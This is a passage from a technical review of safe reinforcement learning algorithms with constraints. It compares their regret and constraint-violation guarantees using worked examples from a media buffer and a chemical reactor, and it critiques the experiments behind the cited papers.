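- The cost that DOPE uses for each step is the estimated cost, plus its own radius, plus $H$ times the summed half-widths of the transition intervals.
- By the value difference lemma, moving from the chosen model to the true one can raise the expected cost by at most $H$ times the difference between their transition probabilities, added up over the steps that the policy visits.
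- The lemma counts those visits under the chosen model, and so does the linear programme. The penalty therefore grows wherever the possible error does.

The true model and the chosen one can be on opposite sides of the estimate, so they may differ by two half-widths, but DOPE's published penalty formula accounts for only one. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use $2H$ when they restate the penalty. The factor of two covers the second half-width and does not change how the regret bound grows.

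DOPE's regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\,S\sqrt{AK},$$

which is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$, or 4.6 in the buffer. It also runs its starting policy for a fixed first period, of order $S^2AH^4/(\tau-c_0)^2$ episodes. Ignoring constants, this is about 550,000 episodes in the buffer, while the corresponding formula for OptPess-LP gives 46 million.

The inflation at a single pair shows a similar difference. If playback removes a packet half the time, DOPE needs about 2 million visits to bring the inflation for the fast service below 0.1, or about 7 million with the doubled charge, while OptPess-LP needs 150 million.

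### The first experiments

Bura and colleagues compared the two algorithms in simulation, along with OptCMDP, an earlier method that is optimistic about the model but not pessimistic about the constraint. They did not scale down the published confidence intervals of the two older methods, and they averaged 20 runs for each problem.

The simplest problem has three states in a circle. At each of six steps, the learner either moves to the next state or stays. Staying earns a reward equal to the state's number but incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 3. (The paper also calls the reward a cost, but then the problem would be trivial, because always moving would be best.) The second problem is the media buffer. In the third, a shop that can store six items decides how many to buy each day for a week.

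The main text lists the cost of the starting policies as 20% of the limit, but the appendix lists it as 10% for the first two problems. Using the lower figure would reduce the reward multiplier calculated above only slightly, from 2,321 to about 2,090.

DOPE and OptPess-LP had no violations in any of the three problems, while OptCMDP exceeded the limits in all of them. DOPE's regret grew steadily while it ran the starting policy, then slowed to the expected square-root rate. OptPess-LP used its starting policy for so long that its regret in the buffer and the shop was still growing linearly when the runs ended. The researchers called its performance "singularly bad". The buffer calculation suggests why, since with unscaled intervals the learner would have needed tens of millions of episodes before it could try another policy.

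OptPess-LP's clean record is therefore weak evidence that its pessimistic test works, because the learner mostly ran a policy already known to be safe. DOPE's record is better evidence because DOPE did go on to explore. But the problems it explored were small simulations that matched its assumptions exactly, and 20 runs are too few to check a small failure probability.

The researchers also varied DOPE's starting policy. Less cautious ones lowered its regret, but not by much.

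### Smaller penalties and larger problems

Yu and colleagues reduced the penalty again. DOPE charges for every step as if the remaining cost could be off by as much as $H$. The total cost of an episode is itself at most $H$, though, so it cannot swing by that much at every step. They prove that the variances of the remaining cost, added up over an episode, come to at most $2H^2$, where a step-by-step worst case gives $H^3$. Their algorithm, DOPE+, has regret of order

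$$\frac{H^{2.5}}{\tau-c_0}\,S\sqrt{AK},$$

again with zero violation. The best known lower bound is $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, which holds even without a constraint. If the safety gap is a fixed fraction of $H$, the two now grow at the same rate with the length of the episode, and a factor of $\sqrt S$ remains between them.

The improvement replaces the main coefficient in the penalty, $2H$, with $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller only if an episode has more than 16 steps. For the ten steps of the buffer, the coefficient would rise from 20 to about 25.

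The same paper repairs a minor flaw in DOPE's proof. The proof relies on DOPE's penalties never rising, so that once the linear programme has a solution, it always has one. But the penalties are calculated from the widths of DOPE's intervals, which depend on the estimated probabilities, so a penalty can rise when an estimate changes. Yu and colleagues still use intervals of this kind for the transition probabilities, but they calculate the penalty from a slightly larger quantity that depends only on the visit counts. The flaw affected the guarantee that DOPE can always find a policy that passes its test, but not the safety of the policies that pass.

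They tested DOPE+ against DOPE on a version of the three-state problem with 30 steps, in five runs of 200,000 episodes. Both had zero violations, and DOPE+ had lower regret. However, the test cannot have used the theorem's exact constants. One term in the penalty is at least $10^4H^2S^2$ times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. Even after 200,000 visits, this term alone would add more than 100,000 to the cost of each step, while the limit for a whole episode is below 30, so no policy would ever have passed. The result supports the algorithm's design but does not test the guarantee with the constants for which the theorem holds.

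All these methods count visits to each state separately, which becomes impractical for a plant with many measurements. Three measurements divided into 20 bands each make 8,000 states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to linear CMDPs, where a list of features describes each state and action, so the learner can use a visit to one state to learn about others. The algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and the number of episodes in which it must use the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

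Some results guarantee zero violation only for the policy the learner finally returns. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes are enough to find a policy that meets the limit and is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, where $\zeta$ is the widest gap that any policy has. No algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Their learner estimates costs optimistically and compensates by using a slightly lower limit. In the buffer, for $\varepsilon=0.1$, it would use 4.975 instead of 5. It may exceed the true limit while it learns, and the paper bounds only its net violation. The policy it returns is a random choice among all those it has tried, so that policy also meets the limit only on average across them.

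### Exploring from the first episode

OptPess-LP and both versions of DOPE begin with a long period on the starting policy. Zuo and Stradi avoid this by mixing policies from the start, as in the earlier catalyst example. No policy can cost more than $H$, so their learner caps every pessimistic cost at $H$. If the policy it wants to try has a pessimistic cost $w$ above the limit, it tosses a weighted coin before the episode and runs the starting policy with probability

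$$\frac{w-\tau}{w-c_0}.$$

In the buffer, $w$ is 10 before there are any data, so this probability is 5/9 and the learner can run an untested policy in four episodes out of nine from the start. The expected cost is at most $\tfrac49\times10+\tfrac59\times1=5$, exactly the limit. OptPess-LP cannot do this because its inflated cost for a single step can be far above 1, although no step can really cost that much, and because it also inflates the cost of the starting policy in the same way, even though it already knows that cost.

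The coin toss comes from an earlier algorithm, S-OPS. Zuo and Stradi give a sharper analysis of it, in which the regret grows with the inverse of the safety gap instead of the inverse square. Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, adds the search for a policy with a wider gap. With $\rho$ for the widest gap that any policy has, the four zero-violation bounds compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Part of the regret that grows with $K$ | Multiplier of $\sqrt K$ in the buffer |
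|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}\,/(\tau-c_0)$ | about 34,000 |
| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}\,/(\tau-c_0)$ | about 7,400 |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}\,/(\tau-c_0)$ | about 2,300 |
| MA-OPS | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}\,/\rho$ | about 5,900 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is useful only for comparing the rows. On the same scale, the lower bound for problems without a constraint is about 200.

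DOPE+ has the smallest bound in the buffer because the starting policy there is already very cautious. The starting policy's gap is 4, and the widest possible gap, from never using the fast service, is 5. MA-OPS does better when the widest gap is more than about $\sqrt H$ times the starting gap. If the starting policy used the fast service 4.5 times per episode, its gap would be 0.5, and the multiplier would be about 19,000 for DOPE+ but would stay at 5,900 for MA-OPS. MA-OPS also allows the rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, which the other three do not. The paper's main text gives proofs but no experiments, so it is unclear how large the advantage would be in practice.

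As with the catalysts, the guarantee covers only the expected cost before the coin toss. If the toss selects the untested policy, that episode's expected cost may be as high as 10, twice the limit.

The same problem exists without a coin toss, because a policy's cost varies between episodes even when its expected total is within the limit. Bura and colleagues warn that a system under DOPE could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states, which might be enough to trip the breakers in a power system.

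## Can it keep a limit at every moment, not only on average?

DOPE and its relatives limit the expected total cost of a batch. A batch can meet such a limit and still spend half an hour too hot. Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 180 °C and a one-hour batch follows this trace:

| Minutes | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 172 | 176 | 183 | 187 | 181 | 175 |

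If the cost of each step is its temperature, the limit on the total is 6 × 180 = 1,080, and this batch comes to 1,074. The cool start and finish offset the 30 minutes above 180 °C.

Counting the minutes above 180 °C is better, but an expected total still averages over batches. A policy could meet a budget of 3 minutes per batch on average by keeping nine batches out of ten at or below 180 °C and overheating the tenth for 30 minutes.

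A budget of zero minutes would rule this out, but the algorithms don't work with a budget of zero. The safe starting policy's cost and the limit would both be zero, so the safety gap between them would be zero, and the regret bounds divide by that gap. Any uncertainty about another policy's cost would also put its pessimistic estimate above the limit. Enforcing a limit at every step therefore requires different methods.

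### When every state has a safe action

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended the linear bandit method to episodes. Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, requires $c_h(s_h,a_h)\le\tau$ at every step $h$ of every episode, and keeps to this with high probability. It makes three main assumptions:

- Rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ features of the state and action.
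- In every state the learner knows a safe action $a_0(s)$, whose cost it also knows and which is strictly within the limit.
- In every state the features of the available actions are star-convex around those of the safe action.

Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state it certifies actions with the same kind of test as LC-LUCB, and gives each certified action an optimistic estimate of the reward from there to the end of the episode. During the episode it plays the certified action with the highest estimate.

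The best action may again be outside the certified set, so the uncertainty bonus needs a factor of

$$\kappa_h(s)=1+\frac{2H}{\tau-c_h(s,a_0(s))} .$$

This is the bandit's factor with $1-r_0$ replaced by $H$, the number of steps, because missing the best action can now reduce later reward by up to $H$. On the scale where 100 °C is 1, a ten-step batch with a safety gap of 10 °C has a factor of 201. The regret over $T$ actions is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest factor in any state at any step. A single state whose safe action is 1 °C below the limit would raise $\kappa$ to 2,001.

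In simulations of 10,000 episodes with three steps each, SLUCB-QVI never violated the constraint. An ordinary optimistic algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward sometimes did, and a larger multiple reduced both its violations and its reward. But the researchers tuned the confidence multiplier by hand, so the simulations do not test the confidence width that the theorem requires.

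As with LC-LUCB, the limit applies to the mean, so the temperature itself can still exceed 180 °C at single moments.

### When some states have no way out

If every state has a safe action, the learner can never corner itself. A reactor with a self-heating reaction may not be so forgiving, because beyond a certain point even full cooling cannot hold the temperature down. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, therefore allow some states to be unsafe in themselves. They attach the cost to the whole transition, from state $s$ through action $a$ to next state $s'$, and call a state unsafe at step $h$ if

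$$\min_a\ \max_{s'}\ c_h(s,a,s')>\tau ,$$

where $s'$ ranges over every next state that has a non-zero probability. In other words, whichever action the learner picks, bad luck could take it over the limit.

Suppose full heating at step 3 brings the reactor to 176 °C, which is within the limit, but may also start a side reaction. Once that reaction starts, the temperature reaches 184 °C at step 4 even with full cooling. A test that checks only step 3 would allow full heating.

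Shi and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-NEW, identifies unsafe choices in advance by working backwards. It first removes the side-reaction state at step 4. Then it removes every action at step 3 that might lead there, and every state at step 3 left with no actions, and so on back to the start. The remaining states and actions form what the researchers call a safe subgraph, which the learner cannot leave by chance.

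Looking ahead also complicates the optimism. Uncertainty about costs at step 8 can rule out an action at step 3, even if the learner knows the costs at step 3 exactly. LSVI-NEW therefore adds separate bonuses for uncertain transitions, for uncertain later parts of the episode and for uncertain earlier parts. Its regret over $K$ episodes is of order

$$\frac{d^{1.5}H^3\sqrt K}{\Delta_c} ,$$

where $\Delta_c$ is a safety parameter, and smaller values make the problem harder. SLUCB-QVI's bound has the same order in $d$, $H$ and $K$. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\max\{dH\sqrt K,\ H/\Delta_c^2\}$, so some dependence on $\Delta_c$ is unavoidable.

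This guarantee is stronger than SLUCB-QVI's because it covers every possible next state at every step. It also requires more prior knowledge. The learner must start with a known safe subgraph and a list of the next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities.

Shi and colleagues argue that every safe algorithm needs this list. If the list wrongly marks a state as unsafe, the learner may never try the best action. If it omits an unsafe state, the learner may enter that state.

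The list is a demanding requirement for a plant. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, any temperature is possible after any action, so no action would pass the test. An engineer would first have to put a hard bound on the disturbances.

### Mapping the safe states first

CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026), works on a finite grid of states where each action leads to one known next state. Only the reward and the safety of each state are unknown. The algorithm needs a set of safe starting states and a bound $L$ on how quickly reward and safety can change with distance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the learner ever visits is then safe.

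The first phase maps the safe region. As in SafeOpt, the learner certifies states near those it has already certified, but it must also be able to reach each new state from the certified region and return through safe states. The learner then travels along a certified path to the most uncertain state from which the region might grow, taking measurements as it goes.

The second phase begins once the learner's uncertainty is below a chosen threshold throughout the certified region. The learner then stays in that region and plans with optimistic rewards.

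CoLSAFE-MDP's main advantage is speed. It estimates each state's safety with a weighted average of the readings within a fixed distance $\lambda$. A new reading changes only a few running sums, so each update takes the same time no matter how much data there is. With standard Gaussian-process calculations, the time grows with the cube of the number of readings.

If all $N$ readings within that distance have equal weight, the half-width of the band is

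$$L\lambda+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\Bigl(\frac{2|\mathcal S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Bigr)} ,$$

where $\sigma$ bounds the noise and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The first term allows for differences between neighbouring states, and more data do not reduce it. In the researchers' test on a 20 by 20 grid, $L\lambda$ was 0.08, $\sigma$ was 0.04 and $\delta$ was 5%. The half-width is then 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08.

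A simulated rover on real Martian terrain used the same settings, with a slope limit of 29°. Because of the permanent margin of 0.08, measured as a gradient, the rover would normally certify only slopes below about 25° as safe, even with unlimited data and an exact estimate.

The margin also limits the reward guarantee. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total reward is 100, and the theorem can guarantee only a policy whose total is within about 16 of the best.

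On the Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations, while SNO-MDP, an earlier Gaussian-process method, had one. CoLSAFE-MDP's first phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and its second phase took 35 seconds, compared with 76.

Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 compared with 674. But the 40 by 40 grid they describe has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct states on it. This problem affects their comparison of coverage but not their timings.

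The algorithm takes less computing time but expands more cautiously, so it needs more measurements. This trade-off suits a rover with a weak processor but is a poor fit for a chemical plant, where ten seconds of computing hardly matter and a single measurement may take a whole batch.

### Why predictions widen with the horizon

CoLSAFE-MDP knows exactly where each action leads. On most plants the learner has to estimate this from data, and temperature and pressure vary continuously. The usual model is

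$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t ,$$

where $f$ is an unknown function and $\omega_t$ is noise. From the data, the learner builds a set of plausible models, namely every $\tilde f$ that satisfies $|\tilde f-\mu_n|\le\beta_n\sigma_n$ for all states and actions. Here $\mu_n$ is the estimate before episode $n$ and $\sigma_n$ is its uncertainty, as in the Gaussian-process bands.

To find out where a plan might lead, the learner carries the whole set forward. After one step, the plausible temperatures form an interval. The second step starts from every point of that interval and adds the model's error again. If $w_h$ is the largest possible error after $h$ steps, ignoring noise, then

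$$w_{h+1}\le L\,w_h+b,\qquad w_0=0 ,$$

where $b$ is the most that the model can be wrong in one step and $L$ is the factor by which the system magnifies an existing difference. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, prove a bound of this kind. In their version, $L$ also depends on how sharply the policy reacts to the state and how quickly the model's uncertainty changes.

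With $b=0.5$ °C, the error can grow as follows:

| $L$ | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 °C | 1.7 °C | 2.2 °C |
| 1.0 | 0.5 °C | 2.5 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 1.2 | 0.5 °C | 3.7 °C | 13.0 °C |

When $L$ is below 1, differences shrink at each step, and the error in the first row never exceeds 2.5 °C. A self-heating reaction magnifies differences, so $L$ is above 1 and the error grows exponentially. With a safety gap of 10 °C, the learner in the last row could not certify any ten-step plan as safe, even though its model is accurate to within 0.5 °C at each step.

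The bound can be too conservative for policies that use feedback. A good temperature controller cools harder when the reactor is hotter, which shrinks differences in temperature. But Ganguly and colleagues' formula treats any reaction of the policy to the state as a possible source of further error, so feedback can only raise $L$.

A backup policy shortens the prediction the learner must make about an untried action. The learner checks only that it could switch to the backup after that action and remain safe. If so, it takes the action, measures the new state and checks again. It still has to predict the backup's behaviour far ahead, but a good backup steers the system towards familiar conditions, where $b$ is small and differences shrink over time.

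GoSafe uses a similar idea to move between separate safe regions. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, several earlier controllers that plan a short way ahead also rely on backup policies, but they are not guaranteed to find the best safe behaviour.

### SOOPER and its way out

SOOPER, the algorithm in that paper, adds such a guarantee. Its backup, called the prior policy, is a cautious policy that the designers trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data.

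Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy to the end. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 5. If the cost so far is 2.0 and the pessimistic remainder is 2.6, the sum is 4.6 and the action goes ahead. If at the next step the numbers are 2.9 and 2.4, the sum is 5.3 and the prior policy takes over. (In the algorithm, later costs count for slightly less.)

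Finding the worst model in the plausible set would be too hard to compute. SOOPER instead predicts with its best estimate and adds a penalty to the cost of each step, equal to the model's uncertainty there times

$$\lambda_{\text{pess}}=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma} .$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d_s$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and a bound on the kernel. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $d_s=4$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the factor is 5,940. A model uncertainty of 0.001 would add almost 6 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. OptPess-LP had the same problem with its penalty, which was safe but crude.

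SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the agent would have switched to the prior policy. The exploring policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would still have collected, so it learns to avoid the switch whenever it can collect more reward without it. When the researchers removed these early endings, the agent kept relying on the prior policy and did not reach the best safe performance.

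With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method provably keeps the expected discounted cost within the budget in every episode. Its regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ is the information gain. With the squared exponential kernel, the average regret per episode therefore tends to zero.

The theorems assume normally distributed noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a plausible set that always contains the true dynamics. The prior policy must meet the budget under every model in the initial set, and its expected cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. In a reactor, the fallback recipe must be at least as cautious as the best safe one from any temperature the learner might reach.

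SOOPER checks the sum at every step, but it guarantees a limit only on the expected total. In the example above, the first 2.0 could have come from two minutes above the temperature limit. A budget of zero would not help, because the sum can never be below zero, so SOOPER would always use the prior policy. The researchers list limits on particular states as future work.

### What the experiments with SOOPER found

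The researchers trained prior policies on five simulated tasks, then changed the dynamics, for example by altering a pole's length or a motor's strength. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks. It earned at least about as much reward as any other method that also kept the limit. The researchers usually averaged costs over 128 runs at a time, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit even when the average did not.

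In a task where a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a marked range, stronger pessimism made SOOPER keep its limits more reliably and reduced its reward only slightly. The researchers chose the penalty factor for this test instead of calculating it from the formula.

On a navigation task, SOOPER started from three prior policies that differed in caution and initial reward. It reached near-optimal performance from all three without breaking the limit.

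A simple backup that just brakes kept the agent safe, but the agent learned more slowly than it did with a trained prior policy, because a trained policy also shows it where to look for reward. For a plant, this suggests that a working recipe is a better backup than an emergency stop.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller made 60 decisions per second. In one version, the prior policy came from a simulator, and SOOPER roughly doubled its reward.

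In the other version, the researchers recorded 25,000 transitions from the real car, about ten minutes of driving, and trained the prior policy on them offline with penalties for uncertainty. SOOPER then improved on that policy in five repeated experiments, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This result is more relevant to plants, which often have years of operating records but no accurate simulator.

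When the car touched a tyre, its kinetic energy at that moment counted against the budget, so a gentle touch used up much less of the budget than a crash. That makes sense for a toy car and a tyre, but a pressure vessel has no equivalent of a gentle touch if its relief valve opens at a fixed pressure.

The safety theorem does not cover these experiments. It assumes that the true dynamics lie inside the band for every state and action. The practical version of SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses the disagreement between their predictions to estimate uncertainty. The researchers found these estimates reliable in practice, but there is no proof that the networks' predictions will disagree wherever they are wrong.

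Designers can recalibrate a network's uncertainty to match its errors on past data. But an uncertainty band that contains the true value 99% of the time on that data may still miss it for the next untried action. The race car results are encouraging for that one system, but they are little help in estimating the probability of failure on another.

### Planning against disturbances

A plant's state also depends on things the controller does not choose, such as the temperature of the cooling water. Ganguly and colleagues treat these influences as an adversary that picks the worst disturbance. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, looks for a policy that earns a high reward and meets its limit even under that disturbance.

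The limit applies to the expected total over an episode, and the algorithm may exceed it while learning. Unlike SOOPER, the algorithm chooses the controller's policy using optimistic estimates of both reward and safety, and subtracts a large penalty for any predicted violation. The theorem bounds the positive-part violation, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes under suitable conditions. Ganguly and colleagues leave zero violation to future work.

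The bound contains a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. This factor comes from the widening of predictions described above. If $C$ is 2, it is 1,024 for a ten-step episode and about a million for twenty steps, so the guarantee is meaningful only for short episodes.

The algorithm also chooses the adversary's actions during training, so at a plant the software would have to create the disturbances itself, for example by reducing the cooling, which few operators would allow.

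In simulations of a pole on a cart and a pendulum, RHC-UCRL settled within its limits, while a version without constraints kept exceeding them. As with SOOPER, the theorem assumes a correct uncertainty band, but the experiments used a group of neural networks instead.

### Exploring without a model of the dynamics

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm that uses neural networks to estimate the total future reward and cost of each action directly, without a model of the dynamics. COX-Q is off-policy, meaning it can reuse data from its earlier policies, so it needs fewer trials than methods that discard old data.

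To explore, COX-Q shifts each action in the direction that raises the optimistic reward. It shortens the shift if the estimated total cost would otherwise exceed the limit. This estimate is the networks' average prediction, not a pessimistic one, so COX-Q does not certify its actions as LC-LUCB and SLUCB-QVI do. The limit is again on the expected total cost. The researchers derive the best direction and length for the shift by assuming that the cost estimates are accurate, and they prove no bound on violations.

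In a driving simulator, COX-Q had between 1,123 and 1,794 collisions and departures from the road over about half a million training steps in each of three traffic scenarios. A more freely optimistic method had between 3,215 and 3,837. CAL, which is cautious about cost and does not explore optimistically, had fewer of these incidents than COX-Q in every scenario, but its final policy collided more often in tests than COX-Q's. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

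They name unreliable uncertainty estimates as the main limitation. Their networks are trained on the same data in similar ways, so their predictions may agree even in situations the data doesn't cover. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, the networks underestimated the cost early in training, and the agent exceeded its limit. A well-run plant would present the same problem because its records contain very few dangerous events.

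## What changes if some violations are allowed?

Zero-violation methods depend on prior knowledge, usually a safe starting action strictly within the limit. Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024), in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, object that operators may not have one, and that the published regret bounds leave out the effort of finding it. Their example is a drug trial in which every dose of one drug needs a matching dose of another to control its side effects. Giving neither drug, the obvious safe start, is exactly on the limit, so the safety gap is zero and the learner has no room to explore.

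If some violations are allowed, the learner can be optimistic about the constraint as well as the reward. It may try any action that the data have not yet ruled out as unsafe. It will sometimes exceed the limit, but each violation gives it data that make the next one smaller.

### Optimism about the constraint

Their algorithm, DOSS (doubly-optimistic safe selection), uses the same kind of confidence ellipsoids as LC-LUCB and changes one sign. LC-LUCB adds the half-width of the band to the estimated cost, while DOSS subtracts it:

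$$\langle x,\hat\mu_t\rangle-\beta_t\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\tau .$$

DOSS plays the action with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass this test for every limit.

ROFUL picks its target in the same way, but DOSS plays the target itself instead of moving back towards a safe action. As with ROFUL, the chosen action's score is at least $r(x^*)$ without an enlarged bonus, and it overestimates the true reward by at most two half-widths. By the same reasoning, its true cost is at most two half-widths above the limit. Adding up the half-widths gives the same bound for both measures:

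$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r(x^*)-r(x_t)\bigr]_+\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[c(x_t)-\tau\bigr]_+\ \text{ are each of order } d\sqrt T ,$$

ignoring logarithms. Neither sum allows cancellation, and neither bound depends on a safety gap.

Suppose the setting in the one-setting reactor can go up to 4, and the temperature at $x=2$ still averages exactly the limit of 180 °C. With no data, the slope could be small enough to make $x=4$ safe, so DOSS tries that first and the reactor averages 190 °C. If the multiplier is 3 and the estimates happen to be accurate, the mean is 181.8 °C at the second setting it tries, 180.9 °C at the tenth and 180.3 °C at the hundredth. The mean therefore approaches the limit from above, rather than from below as it does with LC-LUCB.

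Over 10,000 readings, the excesses add up to about 600 degrees, an average of 0.06 °C per reading. But the first reading is as far above the limit as the equipment allows, and the only protection then is the range of settings the operators permit.

### Where the loss falls

DOSS has no regret in this example, because every setting above the limit earns more than the best safe one. Its loss consists entirely of violations, while LC-LUCB's is all regret. Gangrade and Saligrama call methods like DOSS soft enforcement. Gangrade and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to these methods too, showing that for every algorithm there is a problem on which either the regret or the violation is at least of order $\sqrt T$.

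Their proof needs only one setting. Suppose the reactor's slope is either 4.9 or 5.1 °C per unit, so the best safe setting is either 2.04 or 1.96. At $x=2$ the two possible means are 0.4 °C apart, and with noise of 1 °C it takes about 100 readings to measure the mean to within 0.1 °C. Until then, every choice is wrong for at least one of the slopes. For example, $x=2$ gives up some profit if the slope is 4.9 and runs 0.2 °C too hot if it is 5.1. Halving the difference between the slopes halves the loss per round but quadruples the number of rounds needed to tell them apart, so the total loss doubles. The difference that causes the largest total loss over $T$ rounds is of order $1/\sqrt T$, so that loss is of order $\sqrt T$.

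This can happen even when every other candidate is clearly worse or clearly unsafe. If the learner knew the limits in such a problem, its regret would grow only like $\log^2T$. In *Safely Optimal*, Das, Azize and Basu find a related difficulty, which is that exactly identifying the best safe policy at the end of a trial is statistically unstable.

Most of the unavoidable loss under DOSS is constraint violation rather than regret. When rewards and limits are linear, the best safe action is at a corner where several limits meet. DOSS soon learns which limits these are, and only their exact positions remain uncertain. Because DOSS is optimistic, it then chooses an action at or just beyond the true corner, where the reward is at least as high as at the corner. Under mild conditions, its regret is of order $d^2\log^2T/\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ measures how clearly the wrong corners are worse or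 unsafe, but its violation remains of order $d\sqrt T$.

The violation also shrinks to order $d^2\log^2T/\varepsilon$ if only excesses larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ count. DOSS does not take $\varepsilon$ as an input, so the result holds for every tolerance at once. In the reactor, the excess falls below 0.5 °C after about 35 readings and below 0.1 °C after about 900. These counts can be up to four times as high if the estimates are as wrong as the bands allow. A tolerance is useful when the limit itself is accurate only to half a degree. If the settings must come from a fixed list, regret and violation both grow like $\log^2T$, because the learner no longer has to locate an exact edge.

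Gangrade and colleagues simulated DOSS on a problem with two settings and one unknown limit, in 30 runs of 10,000 rounds. Average regret was close to zero, although a few runs reached about 100. By round 5,000, DOSS had almost stopped exceeding the limit by more than the tolerance of 0.05. They also found that DOSS's violation was considerably better behaved than the regret of Safe-LTS, an earlier zero-violation method.

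### Putting a price on violation

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) had already applied double optimism to control over many steps. Its algorithm, OptCMDP, chooses a policy and a plausible model together, as DOPE does, but estimates the cost optimistically instead of adding a penalty to it. OptCMDP assumes that a safe policy exists but does not require one to be known in advance. Because the true model is among the candidates, at least one policy always satisfies the constraint on estimated cost.

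OptCMDP's regret and positive-part violation are both of order $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, in the form that Liu and colleagues use for comparison. In the media buffer from the DOPE experiments, the multiplier of $\sqrt K$ is about 13,600 for OptCMDP and 34,000 for OptPess-LP. The OptPess-LP multiplier is larger by a factor of $H/(\tau-c_0)$, which comes from requiring zero violation.

Both OptCMDP and a simpler version, OptCMDP-bonus, have to solve a linear programme before every episode. Efroni and colleagues therefore also analysed two algorithms that need less computation. These multiply the cost by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. They can then plan as if there were no limit, working backwards from the last step. After each episode, they raise the multiplier if the estimated cost was above the limit and lower it if the cost was below. Methods that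 adjust a policy and a multiplier in turn are called primal-dual.

The penalty for violating the constraint adjusts only after each episode, so the constraint cost can swing above and below the limit. Efroni and colleagues could prove bounds of order $\sqrt K$ for the two algorithms that need less computation only if safe episodes may cancel unsafe ones. They left open whether a primal-dual method could do better.

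OptPess-PrimalDual, by Liu and colleagues, is a compromise between pricing and pessimism. The operators must know that some policy has an expected cost of $c_0$, strictly within the limit, but they need not know which policy it is. They might know this from the published figures of a similar plant. Before each episode $k$ the learner:

1. Estimates both reward and cost optimistically, lowering the cost of each step by $1+HS$ confidence radii. OptPess-LP raises it by the same amount.
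2. Runs the policy with the highest reward after subtracting $\lambda_k/\eta_k$ times the cost, where $\eta_k=(\tau-c_0)H\sqrt k$.
3. Updates the price to $\lambda_{k+1}=\bigl[\lambda_k+\tilde c_k+\epsilon_k-\tau\bigr]_+$, where $\tilde c_k$ is the optimistic cost of that policy.

The pessimism is all in $\epsilon_k$, a safety margin that makes the price rise as if the limit were stricter than it is. It shrinks roughly like

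$$\epsilon_k\approx5H^2\sqrt{\frac{S^3A\,\log(k/\delta')}{k}},\qquad \delta'=\frac{\delta}{16S^2AH} .$$

Over $K$ episodes, the margins add up to about $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\log(K/\delta')}$. The errors from optimistic cost estimates add up to at most about $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\log(K/\delta')}$, and the final value of the dual variable adds a smaller term. The margins eventually outweigh both, so the net violation stays below a constant however long the learner runs. The regret is of the same order as OptPess-LP's.

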